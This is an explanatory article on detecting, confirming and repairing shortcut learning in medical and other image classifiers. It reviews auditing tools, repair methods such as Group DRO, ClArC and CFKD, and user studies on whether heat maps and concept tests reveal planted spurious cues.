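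The permutation test probably overstates the certainty. The team used Grad-CAM for most experiments, and its coarse grid (7 by 7 cells in one of their networks) gives neighbouring regions nearly the same values. Shuffling treats those neighbours as independent, which makes accidental agreement seem rarer than it is. The balanced model used as a reference may also have shortcuts of its own.

### Several shortcuts in one dataset

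OSCAR combines each region's ranks over all the images, so it relies on the cue staying in roughly the same place. If markers appear in the top left corner of half the films and the bottom right corner of the other half, neither corner may stand out in the median ranks.

Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, keep the images separate for longer, comparing the three models' rankings within each image to produce two maps. The shortcut map shows where the tested model agrees with the attribute model beyond what the balanced model explains. The task map shows where the tested model agrees with the balanced model beyond what the attribute model explains. They then use clustering to find recurring pairs of maps. In the preferred version, an image can belong partly to several of the eight groups, so a film with two cues doesn't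 have to be assigned to a single group.

On chest films, the shortcut maps concentrated around the breast shadow or below the lungs, and the task maps highlighted the lungs. One group of CelebA images was especially revealing. Of the ten photographs that fitted it best, nine showed men, eight showed blond people, and the model got nine wrong. (The team displayed the groups with the most errors, so this one isn't typical.)

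The groups also provide a better way to choose which cases to inspect. The team measured each group's error rate on half of the test images and used it to predict the risk of error on the other half. For example, an image that belongs 70% to a group with 40% errors and 30% to a group with 10% errors has a risk score of 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 10% = 31%. The 20% of images with the highest scores contained between 31.5% and 73.8% of the errors, depending on the dataset and network, while a random 20% would contain 20% of the errors on average.

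The selection is less stable than one would expect from those figures. When the team repeated the procedure with independently trained models, any two runs shared only 26% to 53% of their selected images.

The maps also don't prove that the model uses the highlighted regions. A region can score highly because both models gave it less importance than expected, not only because both gave it more. When Achara and colleagues covered the regions that the shortcut maps highlighted, the gap between the groups of people with the highest and lowest accuracy shrank by 11.8 percentage points in one chest X-ray test, but grew by up to 9.7 points on tissue slides from different hospitals. They suggest that the cue and the signs of disease may be harder to separate in the slides.

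### What the developer must know first

The methods differ most in how much of the answer the developer has to supply.

| Method | What she must supply | Cues it can easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Summed SHAP values | Features with the same meaning in every case | Rare ones, if she looks only at averages |
| SpRAy | No prior suspicion, but an eye for odd clusters | Those in very few images, or in every image of a class |
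| Segment Attribution Tables | Names for the parts, or a network that chooses them | Those with no name or outline |
| OSCAR | A recorded attribute and enough data to balance it | Those unrelated to the attribute, or that move around |
| Shortcut groups | The same as OSCAR, plus correct labels to score the risk | Those unrelated to the attribute |

SpRAy is the natural first choice for a fracture detector when nobody suspects a particular shortcut. If a cluster of maps highlights the corners of the films, the developer can prompt a segmentation network with "printed letter" and measure how often letters receive a high rank. If she suspects that the detector relies on whether a film came from the emergency department, but sees nothing odd in the films, OSCAR is more useful, provided that the hospital recorded the department for each film. She also needs enough emergency films without fractures,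 and enough films with fractures from other departments, to train the balanced model, and a hospital with a severe shortcut problem may have very few of either.

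## Confirming a suspected cue and repairing the model

If a heat map highlights a marker, the fracture detector may be relying on the marker, or the map may be wrong. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) recommends such maps for exploring a medical model's errors but considers them weak evidence of risk by themselves. It also counts a correct answer as an error if the model clearly reached it by a flawed process, because that process is likely to fail on other patients. To find out whether the detector relies on the marker, the developer has to change the marker and see whether the output changes.

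### Removing, adding and swapping the cue

She can start by taking films that the model flags, painting over the marker to match the background, and counting how many films the model stops flagging. Films with a marker and no break are the most informative, because a break alone may keep a film above the threshold.

She can also paste the marker into clean films, meaning films without a marker that the model doesn't flag. The *spurious score* is the share of clean inputs that switch to the cue's class when she adds the cue:

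spurious score = clean films that switch to "fracture" / clean films tested

Suppose she pastes a marker into 100 normal films and the model now flags 62 of them, a spurious score of 0.62. She then pastes a blank patch of the same size in the same place on the same films, and the model flags 4. At least 58 films therefore switched because of the marker's appearance, not just because something covered that spot. With 100 films, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, about 52% to 71% for the marker and 2% to 10% for the blank patch, but they are far from overlapping.

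The spurious score depends on the threshold. In the simple fracture model, adding a marker to a film with neither feature raises the probability from 0.12 to 0.73, so the spurious score is 1 with a threshold of 0.5 and 0 with a threshold of 0.8. She should also record the change in the model's score, which is 3 points at either threshold. The number of false alarms also depends on how common markers are. If 10% of normal films carry one, a spurious score of 0.62 implies about 6 extra false alarms per 100 normal films.

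The effect can be large in real models. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* describes a skin-cancer model that learned to associate clinicians' skin markings with malignant lesions. It produced 40% more false positives on images with those markings.

DeGrave and colleagues swapped the left-right markers between two chest films from different classes. Swapping a cue this way provides a control because both films undergo the same kind of edit. If the model were reacting only to signs of editing, there would be no obvious reason for one score to rise and the other to fall. The method works only if the two classes carry different versions of the cue.

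None of these edits is practical for a cue that the developer can't isolate, such as a scanner's noise. She needs a matched test set instead, like the one that exposed the flaw in the Mount Sinai hip-fracture model. She can build one only if the hospital recorded which scanner took each image.

She can also try the model at another hospital. A large drop in performance there would show that something the model learned doesn't transfer, but it wouldn't identify the cause, since the new hospital's patients may be older or its films blurrier. *Systematic auditing is essential to debiasing machine learning in biology* therefore has developers first test a model on an independent dataset to detect a bias, then modify the data or the model to confirm or reject each suspected cause.

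A developer who tests many cues will eventually flag a harmless one by chance. If she tests 20 harmless cues at the usual 5% significance level, she should expect one false positive. Liu and colleagues give a similar warning about testing many small subgroups of patients and advise confirming any suspicious result in a larger sample.

### Tracing the cue to training images

These tests can show that the model uses the marker, but not which training films taught it to. An *influence function* estimates this. Koh and Liang adapted the idea from statistics to neural networks in 2017, and Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, give the formula:

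influence = −∇*L*(test)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(train)

Here *L* is the loss (the number that training reduces) on a single film. Each ∇*L* is the gradient of that loss with respect to the network's parameters, and *H* is a table of second derivatives that describes how the average training loss curves. The resulting influence estimates how the loss on the test film would change if training had given the training film slightly more weight. A negative influence means that the training film helped. Dividing the influence by −*N*, where *N* is the number of training films, estimates the effect of leaving the film out, so the network does not have to be retrained.

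The table *H* is a problem because it has a trillion entries for a network with a million parameters. *H* may also lack a usable inverse if training stopped early, so developers add a constant to its diagonal. Even then, the films with the highest influence are often mislabelled or unusual ones that recur for different test films.

Bacha and George got better results by leaving out *H* and measuring the angle between the two gradients:

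similarity = cos(∇*L*(train), ∇*L*(test))

A similarity near 1 means that a training step that reduces the loss on the training film would also reduce it on the test film. The method then computes the slope of this similarity with respect to each pixel of the training film. The result, a *training feature attribution*, is a heat map drawn on the training film instead of the test film.

Attribution maps on influential training examples can help explain errors caused by the absence of a cue. Bacha and George added a red square to training photographs of sheep but not to those of cows. The network then often mistook sheep without the square for cows. For one such error, Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep and couldn't highlight the square, which wasn't in the test photograph. The most influential training photographs showed sheep with the square, and their attribution maps highlighted it. A fracture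 detector that misses breaks on unmarked films poses the same problem.

To check the maps, Bacha and George took 1,000 pairs of training and test images from another collection. They kept only the 20% of pixels that their map ranked highest in each training image, took one more training step on those pixels, and measured the loss on the test image. The loss fell by an average of 0.078, whereas it rose by 0.083 when they kept a random 20% of the pixels instead. The maps evidently contain real information, although the red square was easy to find and the researchers had planted it themselves.

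### Editing an image until the answer changes

A *counterfactual image* is a version of an image with the smallest realistic change that reverses the model's decision. If the developer asks for a counterfactual of a flagged film and only the marker disappears, she has found a shortcut without guessing the cue. Delzer and Bender show an example from a network trained to recognise smiles in watermarked photographs. One counterfactual changed the person's mouth, as it should, but another left the mouth alone and made the watermark bolder.

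The counterfactual must be realistic because faint noise that no person would notice can also change a network's answer. Such an *adversarial example* does not show anything about the concepts the network uses. Delzer and Bender used a method that avoids adversarial examples by making its changes through a diffusion model, a network trained to generate realistic images. The method also follows the gradients of a smoother copy of the classifier, changes one feature at a time, and blocks features it has already changed so that the next counterfactual must change a different one.

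But the diffusion model learns from the same films as the classifier. If almost every fracture in those films appears with a marker, the diffusion model may remove both, and the developer won't be able to tell which removal changed the classifier's answer.

### Auditing the data before training

Developers can look for likely shortcuts before they have a model at all. ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) reported in July that researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration had built a tool for this. The tool is G-AUDIT, which Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025) describe in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*. It gives each recorded attribute of the data, such as the patient's age or the year of the image, two numbers:

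- *Utility* measures how much the attribute reveals about the correct answer. It is the mutual information *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y*|*A*), the drop in uncertainty about the label *Y* once the attribute *A* is known, with a correction for chance.
- *Detectability* measures how well a network can recover the attribute from the image. The tool trains a network to predict *A* and computes the mutual information between its predictions and the true values.

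An attribute is a potential shortcut only if it scores high both on how well it predicts the answer and on how well it can be detected in the image. Even a cue that predicts the answer perfectly can't mislead an image model if it leaves no trace in the image.

If markers usually accompany fractures, a network could appear to detect a marker when it is only recognising the fracture. G-AUDIT therefore measures detectability by training one network on the fracture films and another on the normal films, so that neither can use the presence of a fracture to predict the marker.

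Drenkow and colleagues audited a collection of 25,331 images of skin lesions for the task of separating malignant from benign ones:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the image | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

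The three riskiest attributes describe the photograph rather than the patient. The team had resized every image to the same dimensions before training, but the networks could still recover the original height and width, probably because these vary with the camera or the clinic.

If half of all films show a fracture, a marker that appears on 63% of the fracture films and 37% of the others has a utility of about 0.05, ignoring the correction for chance. Although that utility looks small, the imbalance is close to the one at which the photoacoustic networks started to rely on the machine. Drenkow and colleagues estimated the possible damage by adding an artificial, perfectly detectable cue with a chosen utility to the training images, then testing the model on images where the cue always pointed to the wrong answer. At the utilities in the top rows of the table, the AUC fell by about 0.2. This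 is a worst case, since real cues rarely reverse completely.

The audit also works on text and tables. In 5,201 passages from medical records that experts had labelled for stigmatising language, the clinical specialty was a riskier attribute than the patient's race or sex for two of the three tasks. In records of 34,386 intensive-care patients, many of the most detectable attributes were missing measurements. A missing test can be a shortcut because doctors choose tests partly by how ill they think a patient is.

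Drenkow and colleagues suggest that their procedure would have found earlier shortcuts, such as watermarks and chest drains, automatically. That would have required a record of which films contained them, or of something closely related. A person also has to decide whether a high-scoring attribute is a shortcut, since a real symptom scores highly on both measures too. *Mount Sinai AI tool detects bias in health datasets* (Becker's Hospital Review) describes another such tool, AEquity, which found both well-known and previously overlooked biases in medical images and patient records.

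### Changing the data or its weights

Once tests have confirmed a cue, the developer can retrain the model. A hospital that bought the detector can't retrain it, but Liu and colleagues suggest that it can add human oversight, restrict the model's use or withdraw it.

The simplest repair is to remove the cue from the data, for example by cropping films or painting over every marker, and then to treat new films the same way. Normalising the images can reduce differences between scanners. Liu and colleagues show a set of brain scans in which the largest differences separated the scans by hospital. After careful normalisation, the scans from different hospitals overlapped.

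If a model's developer can't remove a cue, she can balance the data so that the cue no longer predicts the answer. Suppose 392 of 400 fracture films and 8 of 400 normal films have a marker. Only 8 fracture films lack the marker and only 8 normal films have it, so a set with equal numbers of fracture and normal films, with and without the marker, can include at most 8 of each kind, or 32 in total.

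*Group distributionally robust optimisation* (Group DRO) keeps all 800 films and gives each group a weight that grows when the model does badly on it. A large network may memorise the 8 films in each rare group, which lowers the loss without improving its ability to recognise fractures. Developers therefore also strongly limit the size of the parameters.

*Deep feature reweighting* (DFR) uses the small balanced set to retrain only the network's last layer. It assumes that earlier layers already detect breaks and that the last layer just gives markers too much weight. It works best if the balanced films were not used to train the network earlier.

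### Penalising attention to the wrong region

With *Right for the Right Reasons*, which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2017, the developer marks the irrelevant pixels and trains the network not to respond to them. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, write its loss function for a film *x* with the correct answer *y* as

loss = ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*) + λ‖*m* ⊙ ∇ₓ*f*(*x*)‖² + β‖θ‖²

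The first term is the ordinary loss for wrong answers. In the second, ∇ₓ*f*(*x*) contains the slope of the output with respect to each pixel, and the mask *m* is 1 for irrelevant pixels and 0 for relevant ones. Multiplying them pixel by pixel (⊙) leaves only the slopes outside the bone, and the term adds up their squares. The last term keeps the network's parameters θ small. The developer sets the weight of each penalty with λ and β.

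In the simple fracture model, the marker's slope is 3, so the penalty is 9λ. Training can reduce the penalty only by making the model less sensitive to the marker. In a neural network, training can also reduce it by making the slope small at the training films while the model still relies on the marker. Suppose a marker adds nothing to the score below 40% brightness and 3 points above 60%, with a steep rise in between. If every training film has either no marker or a fully bright one, the slope and the penalty are zero on all of them, but adding a marker still raises the score by 3.

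Ghitu and colleagues close this gap by penalising the largest slope anywhere near the film:

loss = ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*) + λ max ‖*m* ⊙ ∇ₓ*f*(*x* + *m* ⊙ ξ)‖

The maximum runs over all changes ξ to the irrelevant pixels up to a size ε. In the example, a search up to ε = 0.5 reaches the steep section, where the slope is 15, so training has to flatten it. A search up to 0.3 would miss that section. If the largest slope within the range is δ, then changing the marker by ε can't change the output by more than δ × ε. The original penalty doesn't guarantee this.

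Finding the exact maximum is impractical for a large network, so Ghitu and colleagues tried three approximations: sampling random changes, searching with gradients, and calculating an upper limit. Accuracy on three real-world benchmarks was on average 6 percentage points higher than with earlier methods, and masks for 20% of the training examples were enough. The accuracy of the masks mattered more than their number. However, a mask cannot separate a fracture from scanner noise when both are in the same pixels.

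### Removing a direction inside the network

When a cue overlaps the evidence, the developer can work on the network's internal values, using a concept vector like those in TCAV. She calculates one layer's average values for fracture films with a marker and for those without, and takes the difference as the marker's direction *v*. All the films should come from one class, or *v* will partly represent the fracture.

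*P-ClArC* (projective class artifact compensation) then inserts a step after that layer. It replaces each film's values *a* with

*a*′ = *a* − *v*(*v*ᵀ(*a* − *z*))

where *v* has length 1 and *z* is the average for films without the marker. Suppose *v* = (0.6, 0.8), *z* = (1, 1) and *a* = (3, 2). The film differs from the average by (2, 1), which is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 units in the marker's direction. Subtracting 2*v* gives *a*′ = (1.8, 0.4). Every film now has the same value in that direction, so later layers can't use it to tell films apart. If the fracture's direction overlaps with *v*, though, the step also removes evidence of fractures.

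*RR-ClArC* (right-reason ClArC) penalizes the square of the output's slope in the direction *v* during further training, without editing the internal values. It resembles Right for the Right Reasons, but applies to a concept instead of a region of pixels.

### Adding counterfactual examples

*Counterfactual knowledge distillation* (CFKD) turns the edited images into training data. Suppose the program removes the marker from a fracture film and the model changes its answer to "normal". An expert looks at the edited film and sees that the bone is still broken. The developer then adds the film to the training set, labelled "fracture", as another example of a fracture without a marker. If the edit removed the fracture, she discards the film.

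The share of edits where the expert agrees that the answer should have changed also measures the model's progress. This method can work even if the original data contain no unmarked fractures, whereas Group DRO and DFR both need some films from every group.

### Comparing the repairs

In their reproducibility study of April 2026, Delzer and Bender compared five of these methods on the nine dataset versions that they had also used to test SpRAy, the method that clusters heat maps. The versions came from five datasets:

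- *Squares*: the network classifies the brightness of a small square, and the cue is the brightness of the background.
- *Smiling*: it recognises smiles in celebrity photographs, and the cue is the boldness of a watermark.
- *Blond*: it recognises blond hair, and the cue is gender.
- *Camelyon17*: it detects breast cancer in tissue images, and the cue is a colour cast that differs between two hospitals.
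- *Follicles*: it judges the maturity of ovarian follicles, and the cue is their size.

The first four had two versions each. In the symmetric version, 98% of one class and 2% of the other had the cue. In the asymmetric version, half of one class and 2% of the other had it. Follicles had a natural imbalance, which the researchers left unchanged.

They trained one standard network on each version and applied every repair to that network. Overall accuracy would have hidden the fault, so they measured accuracy separately for each of the four combinations of class and cue in the test images. The table shows the accuracy on the worst group, in per cent. The methods that need group labels had correct ones.

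| Dataset | Before | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8 | 88.3 | 53.6 | 37.3 | 50.3 | 4.8 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0 | 78.0 | 81.0 | 63.0 | 58.8 | 50.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 7.3 | 51.2 | 32.6 | 27.6 | 4.8 | 34.1 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 1.0 | 84.4 | 65.4 | 14.3 | 42.7 | 1.5 |
| Blond, symmetric | 38.2 | 52.1 | 55.8 | 38.8 | 39.4 | 35.8 |
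| Blond, asymmetric | 40.6 | 67.9 | 66.1 | 55.8 | 43.0 | 41.8 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 9.2 | 45.9 | 68.7 | 62.6 | 53.9 | 23.0 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42.1 | 36.2 | 54.9 | 65.3 | 75.6 | 60.5 |
| Follicles | 48.1 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 70.8 |

Delzer and Bender conclude that the explanation-based methods (P-ClArC, RR-ClArC and CFKD) generally did better than the other two, Group DRO and DFR. Worst-group accuracy, averaged over the nine versions, rose from 22% to 63% with CFKD and 61% with RR-ClArC, but only to 48% with P-ClArC, the same as with Group DRO. DFR reached 36%. CFKD also had the best average accuracy across the four groups on six of the nine versions.

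The comparison put DFR at a disadvantage. To give every method the same data, the researchers had DFR reuse training images instead of new ones. In most cases the network already classified all 32 of these images correctly, so it had almost nothing left to learn from them. On Follicles, where the balanced set had 372 images, DFR performed better on the worst group than any other method.

CFKD, however, used as its "expert" a second network trained on balanced data, which a developer with a shortcut problem wouldn't have. She would need a person to judge the edited images instead, and four edits for each of 1,000 training and validation images would require 4,000 judgments. CFKD also failed on the asymmetric Camelyon17 data, where worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. The edited tissue images looked plausible, and the researchers couldn't find out what had gone wrong.

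### Missing labels and unreliable settings

The four methods other than CFKD need to know which images contain the cue. When Delzer and Bender replaced the correct labels with labels from SpRAy, most results got worse. RR-ClArC's worst-group accuracy dropped from 32.6% to 12.6% on the symmetric Smiling data, and from 66.7% to 45.8% on Follicles, below the unrepaired network's accuracy. Only a fifth of the 30 non-smiling faces that SpRAy put in the rare group belonged there.

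Some results improved with the worse labels, which suggests a problem with how settings were chosen. Each method has settings, such as the layer at which to compute *v*, and the researchers chose them by measuring accuracy on validation images. Except on Follicles, each rare group had only two such images, so its measured accuracy could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. In a symmetric version, with two rare groups and four rare validation images, a repaired network whose true accuracy on such images is 50% has a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four right. If 100 settings all produced networks with that true accuracy, about six would score 100% on the rare groups.

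This probably hurt the explanation-based methods that needed extensive searches for good settings. On the asymmetric Blond data, P-ClArC's validation accuracy was highest at the first layer, but its test accuracy was highest at the sixth. RR-ClArC was especially sensitive to its settings, and those that worked on one dataset could fail on another. Group DRO had few settings to tune, which may be why its results were steadier.

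A developer with few counterexamples should therefore use them for validation before trying a complicated repair. Even 50 unmarked fractures and 50 marked normal films would make her much less likely to choose a model that did well only by chance. If she can crop the marker out, she may not need the other methods.

### When a repair only cleans the heat map

When training penalizes explanations, the network may learn to keep using the marker in a way that the map doesn't show, as in the example with the steep rise in brightness. This would improve the map and reduce the penalty, just as ignoring the marker would.

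In *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification*, Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues (2026) train a classifier on chest X-rays while a second network learns to distinguish the classifier's heat maps from outlines of the lungs. The classifier's loss is lower when the second network classifies its heat maps as lung outlines. After this training, more of the highlighting fell inside the lungs, and classification improved.

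The team measured reliance on the background as the share of the heat map's colour outside the lungs. Training had pushed this kind of map towards the lungs, so one would expect that share to fall whether or not the model still used the shortcut. The maps come from the network's last convolutional layer, where a cell over the lung can contain information from a large part of the film. A marker could therefore affect the score through a cell inside the lung outline. Like Grad-CAM's maps, these also leave out evidence against a class.

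The improvement in classification isn't conclusive either, because the test films came from the same collection as the training films and could contain the same cues. The team had also added altered copies of films in the rarer classes before dividing the data, so copies of one film could have ended up in both sets. Batchuluun and colleagues caution that a map concentrated on the lungs isn't direct proof of a correct classification.

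To check a repair, the developer should repeat the tests that don't use a heat map. She pastes the marker into clean films that played no part in the repair and compares the spurious score with the score for a blank patch. She should vary the marker's brightness and position, since a penalty may have worked only for the versions in the training data. If the marker flipped the prediction for 62 of 100 films before the repair and still flips 55 afterwards, the shortcut is still there, even if the heat map no longer highlights the marker. If it flips 5 and the blank patch flips 4, the model has probably stopped using that marker.

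She also needs to measure how many unmarked fractures the repaired model finds, because a model that flags nothing would have a spurious score of zero. She should repeat the matched test for the scanner and the department too, since a network that can no longer use the marker may rely more on another cue that predicts the same answer.

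## Whether people find unknown shortcuts with these explanations

The tests that confirm a cue all require the developer to suspect it first. She pastes a marker into clean films, for example, because she already thinks the marker matters. Heat maps and concept tests are supposed to raise such suspicions. To see whether they do, researchers build models with a known fault, show the explanations to people who haven't been told about it, and record who notices it.

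### Models with a planted fault

*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes an engineer who receives a finished model for detecting knee arthritis on X-rays. Nobody has told her that the model relies on a hospital tag.

The researchers trained faulty and normal models for three tasks: judging a child's stage of growth from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray, and naming a dog's breed. For each faulty model, they added one of three cues to the training images of one class, such as children before puberty: a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background. They counted a model as faulty if its spurious score was above 0.85 for one of these cues, and as normal if it was below 0.1 for all three.

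They then compared heat maps by their structural similarity (SSIM):

- *Known cue*: the faulty model's map of an image with the cue, compared with an ideal map that highlights only the cue. A high value is good.
- *Unknown cue*: the faulty model's map of a clean image, compared with a normal model's map of a clean image. A high value is bad, because nothing in the map would alert the engineer.
- *False alarm*: a normal model's map of an image with the cue, compared with the faulty model's map. A high value is bad, because the normal model would look faulty too.

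These are the average values for the hand X-rays:

| Method | Tag: known | Tag: unknown | Tag: false alarm | Blur: known | Blur: unknown | Blur: false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 |

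The team counts similarity of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The faulty model's maps highlighted the tag in images that contained it, and results for the stripes were similar. No method reliably revealed the blur, even on blurred images, probably because a blurred background has no outline to highlight.

### Why a clean image gives nothing away

A heat map can only highlight what is in the image. Patient A's film has no marker, so a sound model with the formula −2 + 4*B* would give it the same attribution as the simple fracture model.

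The unknown-cue values seem to contradict this. Three of the four methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39 for the tag, which is only weak similarity on the team's scale, so the two models' maps of clean images did differ. But the engineer has only one model and can't compare a faulty one with a normal one. A value of 0.37 may also reflect ordinary variation between networks, since the same three methods scored below 0.5 in Arun and colleagues' retraining test.

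### False alarms

An engineer who does look at a tagged image faces the opposite problem, because normal models' maps also tend to highlight the tag. On the dog photographs, a plain gradient map from a normal model had a similarity of 0.76 to the ideal map that highlights only the tag. The faulty model's map had a similarity of 0.71. Judged by that figure, the sound model looked slightly guiltier than the faulty one. (SSIM also rewards shared blank areas, which may inflate both numbers.)

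A highlighted tag is weak evidence by itself that a model is faulty. Suppose a method highlights the tag for 90% of faulty models and 60% of normal ones. Seeing the highlight then multiplies the odds of a fault by only 1.5. If one model in ten is faulty, the highlight raises the probability of a fault from 10% to about 14%.

### Concepts and influential training images

Concept testing with TCAV produced fewer false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues found that its scores differed significantly between faulty and normal models when the concept tested was the tag or the stripes, but not when it was the blur.

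The team then left the cue out and compared the models using only six parts of the hand that radiologists inspect, such as the wrist. The scores for faulty and normal models were not significantly different. An engineer who tested only these medical concepts would have found no sign of the fault.

One way around this is to let a program propose the concepts. ACE does this by cutting images into segments and testing those. But its segmentation step isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples the team tried, and it was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

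The team also ranked training images with influence functions. For a tagged test image, more of the top-ranked training images had tags when the model was faulty. The engineer would have to choose such a test image and then notice the tags. One measure of quality, the share of top-ranked training images in the same class as the test image, could even reassure her. It rose in the faulty models, presumably because all the tagged images belonged to one class.

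### Two hundred people judge a model

Similarity scores don't measure what a person would notice, so the team recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. The participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The team warned only some participants, chosen at random, about possible spurious cues. The table gives the median ratings.

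| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (predictions only) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept testing | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no explanation led people to reject the faulty model. With one, only concept testing did, and only for the visible cues.

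"Ineffective" is a little harsh for these results. Among people who had no warning, all three explanations lowered the median rating of the faulty model from 4 to 3, and the differences from the predictions-only group were statistically significant. Influential training images also lowered the rating of the normal model, so they may have made people more critical of any model. SmoothGrad and concept testing left the normal model at 4, so they seem to have raised some doubt about the faulty model, though not enough for people to reject it. That may be enough for a developer, who can follow up a doubt with a test, but it is less useful to someone who has to approve or reject the model on the spot.

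### When the predictions look right

An earlier experiment suggests why people hesitate. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network on pictures that showed every bird against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network then sorted animal-free pictures of sky and bamboo with 97% accuracy, so it had plainly learned the backgrounds. The team tried 15 heat-map methods on it, and the maps reflected the background, scoring 0.78 to 0.98 for similarity to a reference map.

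In a separate study, 54 people played quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. They saw photographs, predicted breeds and heat maps, and rated whether the model was ready for sale on the same scale from 1 to 5.

| Model | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on some wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

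Most participants said that the background model's maps failed to highlight what they expected, but some of them still recommended the model. They rejected the model trained on wrong labels more firmly, and overwhelmingly gave its predictions as the reason. The maps would have been little help there, since in a separate comparison, a network trained with the wrong label for an image gave nearly the same map of it as one trained with the right label.

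People who judge a model by its predictions will catch many faults, but they are likely to miss a shortcut, because the predictions are right as long as the cue is present. In the husky experiment, by contrast, participants saw two errors, and both were clues that the model was using the snow. Adebayo and colleagues add that their participants may have relied on predictions because they could recognise dog breeds. It's unclear what people would do with X-rays they can't read.

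### A signal that people can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, challenged the pessimistic conclusion by replacing the human judge with a classifier. For each cue, they:

1. trained 100 faulty models and 100 normal ones;
2. computed explanations for 70 of each, and trained a classifier to tell from an explanation which kind of model it came from;
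3. tested the classifier on explanations from the remaining 30 of each.

The classifier's accuracy is the score, and 0.5 is guessing. The idea comes from information theory. For an ideal classifier, the average loss, measured in bits, would be

loss = 1 − *D*

where *D* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of explanations. It is 0 if they follow the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. Real classifiers fell short of the ideal, so the team report accuracy instead.

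The images came from two collections of simple computer-drawn shapes, one flat and one three-dimensional. The cues were a small square in the corner, a stripe, and noise over the whole image.

| Cue | Flat: heat maps | Flat: influential images | Flat: concepts | 3D: heat maps | 3D: influential images | 3D: concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
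| Stripe | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

Every explanation carried some information about the fault. The classifier could identify faulty models even from integrated-gradients maps of clean images whose classes were unrelated to the cue. Its accuracy on these maps was at least 98% for the 3D shapes and 59% to 69% for the flat ones. Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in the 3D maps that would alert a person to the fault.

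They also criticise the similarity measures of the 2022 study. In a test with artificial explanations, heat maps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the known-cue measure, compared with 1.000 for perfect ones. A reader who saw only the 0.965 would think the method worked.

The two studies can both be right, because Cardozo and colleagues measured whether the maps contain a trace of the fault, while Adebayo and colleagues measured whether a person can use it. The classifier was also trained on 140 labeled models, 70 of which had the cue it was meant to detect. An engineer with one arthritis model has no such collection. To build one, she would have to guess the cue and plant it, but she could then test her model by pasting that cue into 100 clean films, which is far less work than training 200 networks. The approach would be much more useful if a classifier trained on some cues could detect others,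 which this experiment didn't test.

### Deciding about one patient

A developer looking for faults in a model can go through thousands of X-rays and spend a day on an odd one. A doctor has one patient and wants to know whether the model's advice is right for that patient. A good explanation helps her accept correct advice and reject wrong advice. An explanation that makes *all* advice easier to accept will raise her accuracy when the model is right and lower it when a shortcut has made the model wrong.

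In an online experiment in 2022, 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest films with advice from a simulated assistant. The advice was right in six cases and wrong in two. Half the design used what the researchers called local explanations, which were boxes drawn around the important part of the film. The other half used "global" ones, which showed a typical film for the suggested diagnosis beside the patient's. (That is a narrow sense of the word, since one typical film says little about how a model behaves over all its inputs.)

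| Advice | Explanation | Correct diagnoses | Time spent on the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Local | 92.8% | 19.0 seconds |
| Right | Global | 85.3% | 22.7 seconds |
| Wrong | Local | 23.6% | 19.6 seconds |
| Wrong | Global | 26.1% | 23.5 seconds |

Boxes helped when the advice was right. In a case of a broken rib, for example, 64% of physicians who saw a box diagnosed it correctly, compared with 46% of those who saw a typical film. When the advice was wrong, about three quarters of diagnoses were wrong with either explanation, and the difference was not significant.

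The researchers also measured "simple trust", which is how quickly a physician agreed or disagreed with the advice. Boxes increased simple trust whether the advice was right or wrong. The physicians didn't seem to be aware of this, since the type of explanation had no significant effect on how useful they found the advice or how confident they felt.

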